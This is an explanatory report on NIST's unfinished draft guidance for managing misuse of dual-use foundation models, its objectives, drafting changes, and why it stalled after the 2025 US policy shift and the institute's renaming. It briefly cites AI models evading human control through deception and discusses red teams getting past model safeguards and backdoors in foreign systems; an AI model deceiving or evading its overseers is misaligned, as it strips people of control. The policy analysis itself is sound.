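# What became of NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models after the 2025 change of US policy

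## What was the guidance, and what did it ask of developers?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods, technical standards and guidance. It has no power to regulate, so companies may ignore its guidelines unless a law or contract makes them binding. In July 2024 NIST published a first draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which is voluntary guidance for companies that build the most capable AI models. It published a much longer second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025, but has not published a final version. Both drafts concern the danger that somebody deliberately uses such a model to do serious harm, for example to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

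Under NIST's internal procedure (NIST, 2020), staff post a draft for public comment, revise it, and then either post another draft or publish the final version. They may later issue an errata update, which corrects wording but not substance, or a new revision, which may change anything. Each version has its own permanent identifier, and a draft's identifier ends in a tag such as "ipd" for an initial public draft or "2pd" for a second. If NIST withdraws a publication, it adds a cover page giving the reason and the name of any replacement. The procedure sets no deadline for finalizing a draft, but NIST can do it quickly. On the day it released the first draft of the misuse guidance, NIST also finalized three related documents that it had issued as drafts earlier that year, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

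### From executive order to draft

The guidance began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, 270 days to write guidelines that would help developers "red-team" their models, or deliberately attack them to find flaws. The guidelines had to cover how to assess and manage the safety and security of "dual-use foundation models", a term the order defined. Within days, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in a press release that a new body inside NIST, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), would lead the government's work on AI safety. AISI, which has since been renamed, wrote the misuse guidance. It released the first draft on 26 July 2024, the order's 270th day, as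 the Center for AI Policy noted in *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

The guidance was voluntary, but the order made NIST's work part of a mandatory reporting scheme. Companies developing potential dual-use foundation models had to tell the government, among other things, how the models performed in red-team tests that followed NIST's guidance. Until NIST had written any, companies had to report whatever tests they had run on a short list of dangers, including help with biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The requirement applied at first to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

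NIST also had authority for the work beyond the order. In the second draft, AISI cited the National AI Initiative Act and a presidential national security memorandum of October 2024 that directed the institute to issue guidance of this kind. The Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) cites both the order and a section of NIST's founding statute. These other authorities matter because President Trump revoked the order days after the second draft appeared and, in a new order in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review what agencies had done under the old one.

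### Four terms

In the order and both drafts, a dual-use foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be able to after an easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's three examples of such tasks are making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

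Misuse risk is the risk that somebody will deliberately use a model to cause harm. In the second draft, AISI added that risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. The guidance does not cover accidents or models that act on aims of their own, although the order's third example seems to describe such a model. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, accepted the narrower focus but noted the need for later guidance on accidents and misalignment.

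Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. It depends on uplift, but also on how many people might try, how often they would succeed and how much damage would follow. NIST worked through a simple case for cyberattacks. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20 per cent of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80 per cent as long, so the attacker can make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm grows in proportion to the number of attacks, a baseline harm of *B* becomes 1.25*B*, and the marginal risk is 0.25*B*. NIST warned that real cases are rarely this simple, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or quicker attacks may attract more attackers.

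### The seven objectives

The second draft has seven objectives. Each objective has numbered practices, and each practice has recommendations and a list of records that a developer could keep to show what it did. An invented company, Larkfield, illustrates how these fit together. Larkfield plans a general-purpose model more capable than any it has sold, and its staff suspect that it could guide a person with no laboratory training through dangerous biological work.

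Developers do most of Objective 1, "Identify potential misuse risk", before training. Under Practice 1.1, a developer forecasts the model's abilities from "proxy models", which are similar models already in use. Larkfield looks at its own last model and two competitors' products, and finds that all three can help students rescue failed experiments. Under Practice 1.2, a developer draws up threat profiles, each covering an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks a model could help with, and the harm itself. Larkfield's most worrying profile describes a lone person with malicious intent and little expertise who wants to obtain and release a known transmissible agent. The draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse includes both the actor and the scenario among its examples.

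Under Practice 1.3, developers estimate, for each profile, how likely and how severe the harm would be, compared with what the actor could do without the model. The appendix divides the obstacles an actor faces into technical, operational and motivational ones. A model can explain why an experiment failed, but it cannot supply a laboratory, although it may suggest ways to manage with less equipment. It can also make a daunting project look feasible. Larkfield puts the novice first because the novice might gain a great deal from its model, while a trained virologist would gain little.

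Objective 2 is to plan. For each worrying capability, the developer works out which protections would be needed and why they would be enough (Practice 2.1), then sets the staff, money, timetable and decision process (Practice 2.2). The plan should include concrete steps to take if later tests show that the protections are too weak. In its plan, Larkfield writes that if the model can coach someone through laboratory work, Larkfield will sell it only with training to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on biological questions and checks on customers' identity. Larkfield will delay the release if the filter fails its tests.

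Objective 3, whose title includes the words "if necessary", is to protect the model from unauthorized access. This means preventing theft of the model's weights (its learned parameters) or of enough information to recreate it. Jailbreaking, or tricking a model that one may lawfully use, is a separate problem. The developer assesses the risk of theft, including by its own employees (Practice 3.1), and maintains security to match (Practice 3.2), for instance by requiring two people to approve sensitive access. AISI was unusually firm that a developer whose safety case relies on keeping the model confidential should build it only after sufficiently addressing the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if that risk grows. Larkfield's novice could not steal the weights, but a criminal group or a foreign state might, and the stolen copy would run without Larkfield's filter or identity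 checks. The appendix adds that a developer may not need the highest level of security unless its own assessment points to well-resourced attackers.

Under Objective 4, which covers measurement, Practice 4.1 starts with cheap automated tests and moves to costlier, more realistic ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. Larkfield's model answers written biology questions about as well as experts do. This result is largely inconclusive, because leading models already often matched experts on such simple tasks when AISI wrote the draft. Biologists next grade the model's laboratory advice for accuracy. Finally, Larkfield pays for an uplift study, in which one group of novices gets the model, another gets only the internet, and both attempt a harmless task that requires the same skills as the dangerous one. The institute advised using enough participants to rule out a worrying effect,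 and looking at the best performers as well as the average, since a few very successful novices may matter even when the average hardly changes. Testers should also try to get the best performance they can from the model, using better prompts, extra tools or further training, because a determined misuser would do the same.

If 20 per cent of the novices without the model finish the task and 35 per cent of those with it do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A developer that cannot afford laboratory work can instead compare its model with one that has already gone through such a study. If its own model scores far lower on related written questions, the developer might conclude that the risk is manageable. Under Practice 4.2, a red team with skills, time and information comparable to a real attacker's tries to get past the model's safeguards. The developer considers waiving its terms of service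 so that the team can work without fear of a lawsuit.

Larkfield then uses these results to decide on release (Objective 5). It collects evidence that its safeguards work, puts in place safeguards proportionate to the risk (Practice 5.1), and estimates the risk that remains (Practice 5.2). The biological appendix gives a rough scale for matching safeguards to risk. Laboratory assistance is "High-Impact Dual-Use", valuable to science but dangerous if misused, so a company might offer it only to people whose institution it has verified, and monitor them more closely. Help with evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders is "Predominantly Harmful", and a company might block it almost entirely. If the remaining risk is still too high, the developer considers changing or delaying the release (Practice 5.3). It should also consider a margin of safety, since people will keep learning how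 to get around safeguards after release. Larkfield first gives access to a small group of university laboratories, through an interface it controls.

Objective 6 applies once the model is on sale. Practice 6.1 is to monitor for misuse, with cheap automated scans first and human review only of what they flag, which also protects most users' privacy. Practice 6.2 is to have a response ready, with clear responsibilities and perhaps drills. In Larkfield's third month, a scan flags a customer who keeps asking how to get a suspicious order past a DNA supplier. A reviewer reads the exchange, closes the account and strengthens the filter. The remaining practices encourage help from staff and outsiders through channels and protection for people who report problems (6.3), a public promise not to sue or ban researchers who test the model in good faith (6.4), and rewards for those who find flaws (6.5).

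Objective 7 covers disclosure. Developers should publish transparency reports on their tests, safeguards and decision process, with a new report for each major version (Practice 7.1). They should also share more detail with other developers and with businesses that use the model (7.2), and report confirmed misuse to other companies and to public incident databases (7.3). In biology, a full account of how a model could help an attacker might be useful to attackers, so the appendix suggests publishing the general method, the types of actor considered and how the company chose its experts, while taking care over detailed scenarios, named pathogens and ways to acquire them. Larkfield publishes the design of its uplift study but keeps the task list private.

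### What changed between the drafts

AISI revised the first draft after comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The most visible change is the added length. The main text of the second draft is 21 pages long, and two new appendices add 28 more. Of those, 16 cover chemical and biological misuse, including Larkfield's scenario, and 12 cover cyber misuse. Another appendix surveys ways of measuring risk.

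The cyber appendix covers the second danger, which differs from the first in both testing and safeguards. Testers can measure many hacking skills directly, in isolated networks, without hurting anyone. Safeguards are harder to design because a request to find weaknesses in code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or a thief. AISI therefore doubted that refusals alone would be enough, and suggested giving a highly capable model to verified defenders first, so they could fix some weaknesses before attackers found them. It added that many organisations are slow to install fixes and that some old systems can no longer receive them.

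Marginal risk is less new than NIST's summary of the changes implies. In the first draft, AISI had already told developers to compare a model with the other resources an attacker has. In the second, it named the idea and used it to define the scope of the whole document. The comparison keeps developers from counting help that an attacker could already get from a search engine as a risk of the model. But the baseline includes other AI models, so if each new model adds only a little risk to the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total keeps rising. AISI does tell developers to update their estimates as the wider situation changes, but the draft sets no fixed starting point from which to measure the accumulated increase.

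Several of the objectives are hard to apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download, because their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. In the first draft's advice on deployment, AISI said that sharing the weights can significantly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. AISI removed that passage from the second draft, though the table of example safeguards still includes a warning that releasing weights is nearly impossible to undo. It instead added "if necessary" to Objective 3 and made some practical suggestions, such as offering a model through a controlled interface before releasing the weights, and working with the websites that host them. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Neither draft tells developers not to release weights. If Larkfield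 released its weights, however, its identity checks and account monitoring would be useless, and it would have to argue that the marginal risk was small or that its safeguards would survive further training by others.

The second draft is still mainly for developers, but it also has a new section with a short paragraph on each of the other groups in the supply chain: companies that rent out computing power, sites that host models, businesses that build products on them, app stores, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and the public. App stores, for example, can set terms of service that reduce misuse, and government agencies can study the most sensitive dangers in classified settings.

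Two other requests from commenters led to smaller changes. In its response to the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked for the objectives to be reordered to follow a model's life cycle, from before training to after an incident. AISI kept its order but added a diagram that places each objective in that life cycle. The software industry's trade association, SIIA, wanted practices that still lacked technical guidance to be labeled "aspirational". AISI did not adopt the label, but it added a footnote conceding that science may not yet allow developers to achieve some objectives in full.

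NIST's summary leaves out a group of changes in wording, nearly all of which loosen what a developer should do.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Consider the risk in light of the organisation's "risk tolerances" |
| Risk still too high before release | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |
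| No safeguard is good enough | Change the development plan, or do not build the model | Change the plan and, if necessary, delay development |
| Margin of safety | Gap between estimated risk and the developer's own limit | Gap between estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world |
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts independent of the developer | Treat independence as one factor in choosing the team |
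| Sharing details of risk management | Recipients are independent and able to publish failings | Recipients are other developers and firms in the supply chain, "as appropriate" |

The first row shows the most important change. Under the first draft, Larkfield would have written down before training how much misuse risk from the novice was unacceptable, and later compared its results with that limit. Under the second draft, it writes down its protections and the reasons for them. It should still record at release that the risk was within its tolerances, but none of the practices include stating those tolerances beforehand, so a company could set its limit after seeing its results.

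### What AISI left to the developer's judgement

Neither draft contains a numerical limit on risk. Larkfield's study found an uplift of 15 percentage points, but the company cannot tell from either draft whether that is too much. Two companies with the same result could make opposite decisions about releasing their models, and both could fairly claim to have followed the guidance. AISI had reasons not to set a limit, since one chosen in 2025 might have had little evidence to support it. AISI described methods for measuring misuse risk as immature, and it warned that success in a test may not carry over to the real world, where an attacker also needs materials, equipment and a way to spread the agent.

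Developers may also meet the objectives in whatever way they "deem appropriate and proportionate", and may replace any practice with another if they can explain why it works as well. They decide, without approval from any outside body, which threat profiles to write, whether a laboratory study is worth the cost, how wide a margin of safety to leave and when the evidence for a safeguard is good enough. Most of the advice in the two long appendices describes what organisations "can" or "may" do.

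The draft is most specific about records. A developer that followed it would have a list of threat profiles, a risk assessment for each, a description of every test in enough detail to repeat it, evidence for each safeguard, and a written basis for the decision to release. Anyone who obtained these records could check whether Larkfield had considered the novice, how it had tested the model, and what it knew when the model went on sale. People could still disagree about whether Larkfield should have sold the model.

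## Was the guidance withdrawn, finished or left as a draft?

NIST left the misuse guidance as a draft. It stopped taking comments on the second draft on 15 March 2025. As far as the public record shows, it had not published a third draft, a final version or a notice of withdrawal by early December 2026, almost 21 months later. No official appears to have explained publicly why the guidance stalled.

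### January to March 2025

AISI released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The Federal Register notice gave the public two months to comment, and its title described the draft as written "pursuant to" Executive Order 14110.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda from the Biden years. He gave no specific reason for revoking this one. He also told the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate".

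Three days later Trump signed a second order, about AI alone. According to its text in the Federal Register, three White House advisers, for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security, were to lead a review of actions taken under Biden's order. They had to look for anything that was, or might be, inconsistent with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. The heads of the agencies concerned then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. Trump also set a 60-day deadline for revising two White House budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. He did not name the misuse guidance.

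Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, and in a second order on 23 January he asked for a review of the actions taken under it. Some later accounts make the second order sound more drastic than it was. In its database of national AI policies, the OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, lists among that order's key provisions the immediate revocation of Executive Order 14110 "and all actions taken under it". Such a provision would have ended the draft, but the order contains none. Lawyers at the time were unsure what would follow, and the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* described the full effect as still under assessment.

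NIST kept the consultation open in the meantime. It updated its web page about the second draft on 4 February, 12 days after Trump signed the second order, and the page still invites comments until 15 March. NIST did not record what it changed that day, and the change may have been trivial.

### What revoking an order changes

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Once a later president revokes it, agencies no longer have to carry out its tasks. Revocation does not automatically withdraw documents that agencies have already published. Agencies also keep the powers Congress has given them, which both of Trump's orders preserve in a standard clause.

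The revocation ended both NIST's duty to write the misuse guidance and the mandatory reporting scheme, in which NIST's guidance would have determined which red-team tests counted. A final version published after 20 January 2025 would have had no such role, and companies could have ignored it.

NIST could still have published a final version. Congress gave it a permanent mission in AI in the National AI Initiative Act, the first legal basis that AISI cited in the second draft. (AISI's footnote cites title 14 of the U.S. Code, which covers the Coast Guard, instead of title 15.) Under the U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2021), NIST "shall" advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI, and support technical guidelines that promote trustworthy systems. The same section lets NIST support research institutes and sign contracts for this work.

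A president cannot repeal these laws, but they are broad. Congress required NIST to work on AI guidelines but did not mention misuse in NIST's mission or set a deadline for guidance on it. After the revocation, NIST still had the authority to finish the document, but these laws did not require it to.

A second presidential instruction lasted much longer than the first. It was the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. NIST had cited it in the second draft because it tasked AISI itself with issuing such guidance.

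Trump could have rescinded NSM-25 on his first day, as Shaw (2025) pointed out that month in *The National Security Memo on AI*. Instead he gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. He replaced NSM-25 only on 5 June 2026, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a notice from the US privacy group EPIC. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called the old memorandum outdated and objected to its "ideological mandates" and to the dependence on single vendors that it had encouraged. Unless Trump had set aside the passage about AISI without announcing it, the memorandum's instruction to issue this kind of guidance stayed in force for more than 16 months after he revoked Executive Order 14110.

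### The record since the comments closed

NIST continued to use the second draft after the change of policy. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, reported on a NIST concept paper about "control overlays", which are sets of security measures adapted to particular uses of AI. NIST planned to build the overlays from four of its publications, including this one, which it still called "Draft NIST AI 800-1".

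The strongest evidence of the guidance's status is NIST's list of current drafts. When NIST (2026) updated the list on 2 March 2026, more than 13 months after the revocation, it included both drafts of the misuse guidance. This is good evidence that NIST had not formally withdrawn them, but NIST leaves old entries on the list, so it is poor evidence that anyone was working on them. The list includes the first draft of the misuse guidance, although the second replaced it, and two successive drafts of a publication on protecting sensitive government information. It also includes a 2020 draft on explainable AI that NIST finalized in 2021.

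The drafts themselves are consistent with the list, since neither has the cover page that marks a withdrawn publication. The second draft still opens with its original title page, which lists Gina Raimondo as Secretary of Commerce. The first draft, as NIST published it, also opens with its July 2024 title page.

No final version, withdrawal notice or official statement about the guidance has come to light from the nine months after that list. In November 2026, NIST issued a draft on a related subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the government's official term for AI). That draft is still open for comment until February 2027.

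### Three documents that NIST finished in time

On the day NIST released the first draft of the misuse guidance, it finalized three other documents: AI 600-1, a guide to the risks of generative AI that accompanies NIST's general framework for managing AI risk; SP 800-218A, on developing AI software securely; and AI 100-5, a plan for international work on AI standards. Going by Akin Gump's summary, NIST took less than seven months to turn each of the three drafts into a final version. A copy of NIST's web page about Executive Order 14110, saved in January 2025, lists the four documents together, three as final reports and the misuse guidance as an initial public draft (NIST, 2025).

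The three finished documents remained final after Trump revoked the order. None of them is on the March 2026 list, and SP 800-218A appears without the word "draft" among the four sources for the control overlays. The White House advisers could have chosen any of the three for revision or rescission, since NIST had written them under that order. But to undo a final publication, NIST would have had to withdraw or replace it and give a reason, whereas it could stop the misuse guidance by taking no action.

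If AISI had called the January 2025 text final, as NIST's procedure allowed, the misuse guidance would probably be in the same position as the other three documents. But there was a good reason for a second round, since nobody outside the government had yet had a chance to comment publicly on the long new appendices.

AISI published its revision 128 days after comments on the first draft closed on 9 September 2024. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, so at the same pace a final version would have appeared around 21 July 2025.

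### Which word fits

| Status | What it would require | Does it apply to the second draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Final | NIST publishes a version without a draft label | No |
| Withdrawn | NIST marks the document as withdrawn and gives a reason | No notice known; still listed as a draft in March 2026 |
| Superseded | A later publication takes its place | Not formally, as far as is known; the second draft did supersede the first |
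| Dormant | The draft stays available, but no work on it is visible | Yes |

"Dormant" covers several situations that outsiders cannot tell apart. NIST may have privately decided to abandon the guidance, or staff may have moved to other work and never returned to it. The Commerce Department may have formally suspended it after the review without saying so, since Trump did not require agencies to announce suspensions. Someone may still be revising the text, though this seems unlikely after 21 months.

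NIST could revive the guidance without a new law or presidential order, but it would need to edit the text. The second draft takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model, and therefore its scope, from the revoked order. It also refers readers to the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and carries the name of an institute that the Commerce Department renamed in June 2025. An editor could make these changes in a few days. Getting approval from the new leadership might be harder, because officials would have to decide whether they still wanted guidance of this kind.

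### Why there is no final version

The documents show the order of events but not whether one caused another. Neither the White House nor NIST appears to have published a list of the actions that Trump's advisers identified in their review, so it is not known whether the misuse guidance was among them.

The new administration apparently did not repudiate the guidance, though it had simple ways to do so. NIST collected comments for seven weeks after the second order, left both drafts online and planned to reuse the second one in its security work. This counts against one possible explanation, that the administration disliked the guidance, although the timing fits and a long list of recommended precautions for AI developers could easily have looked like an obstacle to American dominance in AI.

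Another explanation is that NIST no longer had anyone pressing it to finish. The first draft appeared on the last day that Biden's order allowed, which suggests that the deadline mattered. With the order gone, a final version had to compete with the new leadership's priorities. NSM-25 still tasked AISI with issuing such guidance, which complicates this explanation. But the memorandum came from the previous president and was under review, so officials may have felt little pressure to act on it.

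The immaturity of the science may also have played a part. AISI considered the methods for measuring misuse risk immature, so staff might reasonably have preferred to wait, or to write about narrower subjects on which they had better evidence. Still, AISI knew about this weakness when it published the second draft, and had dealt with it by adding caveats.

NIST did not stop all its work on AI guidance. In March 2025, the month comments on the misuse guidance closed, it finalized a guide to attacks on AI systems that it had first published in January 2024. Unlike the misuse guidance, which is about people who use working AI systems to do harm, that guide is about people who make the systems malfunction. It also did not depend on Biden's order in the same way.

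The change of policy is the most likely cause, probably more through neglect than through a decision to drop the guidance. Revoking the order removed the deadline and the link to mandatory reporting, and it left the guidance associated with a president whose AI policy the new administration had rejected. Any official who wanted to finish it would have had to argue for it, but leaving it unfinished required no action.

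## How did the institute's mission change?

On 3 June 2025, eleven weeks after comments on the second draft closed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept most of the institute's work on misuse, dropped much of its other work on safety, and added tasks related to foreign AI systems and foreign regulation. A year later, President Trump issued an order that set up a government review of the most powerful models but does not mention CAISI.

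### The old goals and the new tasks

In May 2024, Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, gave the institute three goals, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*: to advance the science of AI safety, to develop and spread good practice, and to support institutions and coordination in the field. She did not limit these goals to particular dangers. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had also said that spring that it would work on watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

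Lutnick replaced the three goals with six tasks, which appear in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with companies | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; unclassified tests |
| Guidance | Good practice in AI safety | Guidelines on the security of AI systems; help with voluntary industry standards |
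| Dangers | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse, in the misuse guidance | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Foreign AI systems | Not among the three goals | Assess their capabilities, their adoption, hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other governments | A global network of safety institutes | Oppose burdensome regulation of US technology; secure US dominance of AI standards |
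| Synthetic content | Watermarking an early priority | Not mentioned |
| Science of AI safety | First of the three goals | Not mentioned, though CAISI develops test methods with other agencies |

The testing agreements survived almost unchanged. They let NIST see major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers, points out that the agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and left out other leading developers. Lutnick wanted more such agreements and made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

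The mission changed most in foreign policy. Raimondo had wanted the institute to work with its counterparts abroad on shared approaches to safety. Lutnick told CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". He also told it to assess how capable and widely used rival countries' AI systems are, and whether they contain backdoors or spread foreign influence.

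Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been justified as national security, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He did not say which standards he meant. The misuse guidance was a voluntary draft, so it could not have limited anyone, and it dealt with weapons and cyberattacks, not political speech. Still, an official reading the statement in June 2025 would have had little reason to think the new leadership was eager for a final version.

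### Was the mission narrowed?

The institute's new mission covers less of AI safety as a whole. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick's list of tasks no longer includes work on labelling AI-generated content or the general goal of advancing safety science. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had hoped that NIST would follow the misuse guidance with advice on accidents and on models that pursue aims of their own. That advice has no obvious place on the list, which mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

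The change did little to narrow the institute's mission on misuse. The three dangers that Lutnick named as the focus of the centre's testing are the same three that AISI covered in the long appendices to the second draft, which suggests that he did not want to stop the government's work on misuse.

However, he did not plainly assign the centre the task of writing guidelines on managing misuse. The task of writing guidelines concerns the *security* of AI systems, which usually means protecting them from theft, tampering and attack. The dangers of biological, chemical and cyber misuse come up under a different task, running evaluations. Officials could have justified finishing the misuse guidance under either task or both together, but they could also have declined to finish it on the grounds that no task required it.

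"Demonstrable" might also exclude risks that a developer has only forecast. Under Objective 1 of the second draft, a developer forecasts dangers before it trains its model, when it can still change its plans easily. If the centre dealt only with risks that somebody had demonstrated in a finished model, it would have little to say about this stage. But Lutnick did not define the word, and evidence from similar models could count as a demonstration.

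The press release should not be read as closely as a statute, and the centre's staff have evidently not read it that way, since NIST published draft guidance on measuring uplift in November 2026. The mandate allowed work on misuse, but the draft guidance on misuse still stalled. This supports the view that it failed because it lacked a sponsor, not because the new mission ruled it out.

### The Action Plan, the leadership and the money

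The White House repeated most of Lutnick's mandate in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, the national strategy it published in July 2025. It asked CAISI to work with developers to test leading models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also asked the centre to assess adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and to study how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party positions. It wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general framework for managing AI risk, which is separate from the draft guidance on misuse.

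The plan is a strategy without the force of law. Congress took it up in January 2026, when a House subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. According to the hearing's charter, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), members wanted to prepare to renew the National AI Initiative Act, the law that gives NIST its permanent mission in AI.

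NIST lacked settled leadership during this period. Kelly had left AISI in February 2025, four months before it changed its name. In June, NIST (2025) showed its outside advisers slides that named Craig Burkhardt as acting director. One slide listed seven more people under "leadership changes", six of them in acting posts, including the chief financial officer and the chief counsel. A slide about changes will tend to list unsettled posts. But a temporary director has less reason than a permanent one to work on finishing a predecessor's long and politically awkward document.

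The centre also had a small budget. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That had to cover testing American models, assessing foreign ones, writing guidelines and representing the country abroad. A single laboratory uplift study like Larkfield's takes biologists, volunteers and months of work, so the centre had to choose what to fund. Finishing an existing draft would have been one of its cheaper tasks, so lack of money is a weak explanation for the missing final version.

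### The bill to put the centre into law

The executive branch created the centre, so a Commerce Secretary can quickly rename it or change its tasks, as Lutnick did. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law. The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, has bipartisan support. It would also change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials.

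The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte himself said the sum was too small for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed, then withdrew, the removal of the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, agreed that the funding should go up and promised to work on it before the bill went further.

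No vote on the bill by the full House or the Senate was known as of early December 2026. The bill may become part of a larger one. Roll Call reported that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan were drafting a wider framework that would establish the centre in law and override many state AI laws. Combining the two could help the centre's supporters pass their proposal, or it could delay them until the much harder dispute over state laws is settled.

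### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, almost exactly a year after Lutnick's announcement, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Much of it concerns defending government networks, and the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts cyber defence and critical infrastructure first. But section 3 created a way for the government to examine powerful models before they become widely available.

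The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term itself. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems, decides which models qualify.

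The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Suppose Larkfield's next model is very good at finding flaws in software. Larkfield can ask the government whether the framework covers the model. If the NSA director decides that it does, Larkfield may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Larkfield and the government choose those partners together. The public may get the model after the partners do. Larkfield may decline to take part, and Trump stated that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence or permit.

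NIST has a modest role in this. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead the work and consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, among others. When the NSA director decides what counts as a covered model, he must consult officials including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but not NIST. Lutnick had told CAISI to lead *unclassified* evaluations, so a classified process did not take away a task he had given it, but it did move the most consequential judgement about a model elsewhere.

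Biden's Executive Order 14110 had made reporting mandatory, tied it to NIST's published guidance, and used a public computing threshold. Under Trump's order, participation is voluntary, and neither companies nor the public can read the full standard, although agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Only cyber capability counts towards the threshold, so Larkfield's first model, which could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work but was not especially good at hacking, would not qualify as a covered frontier model. For biology, the government still had CAISI's voluntary tests and the unfinished misuse guidance.

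The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a shift from AI safety towards AI security, though it noted that some of the tasks resemble those in Biden's order. It cautioned that important developers might refuse to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and that Trump had provided no new money and had not made clear which organisations should do the technical work.

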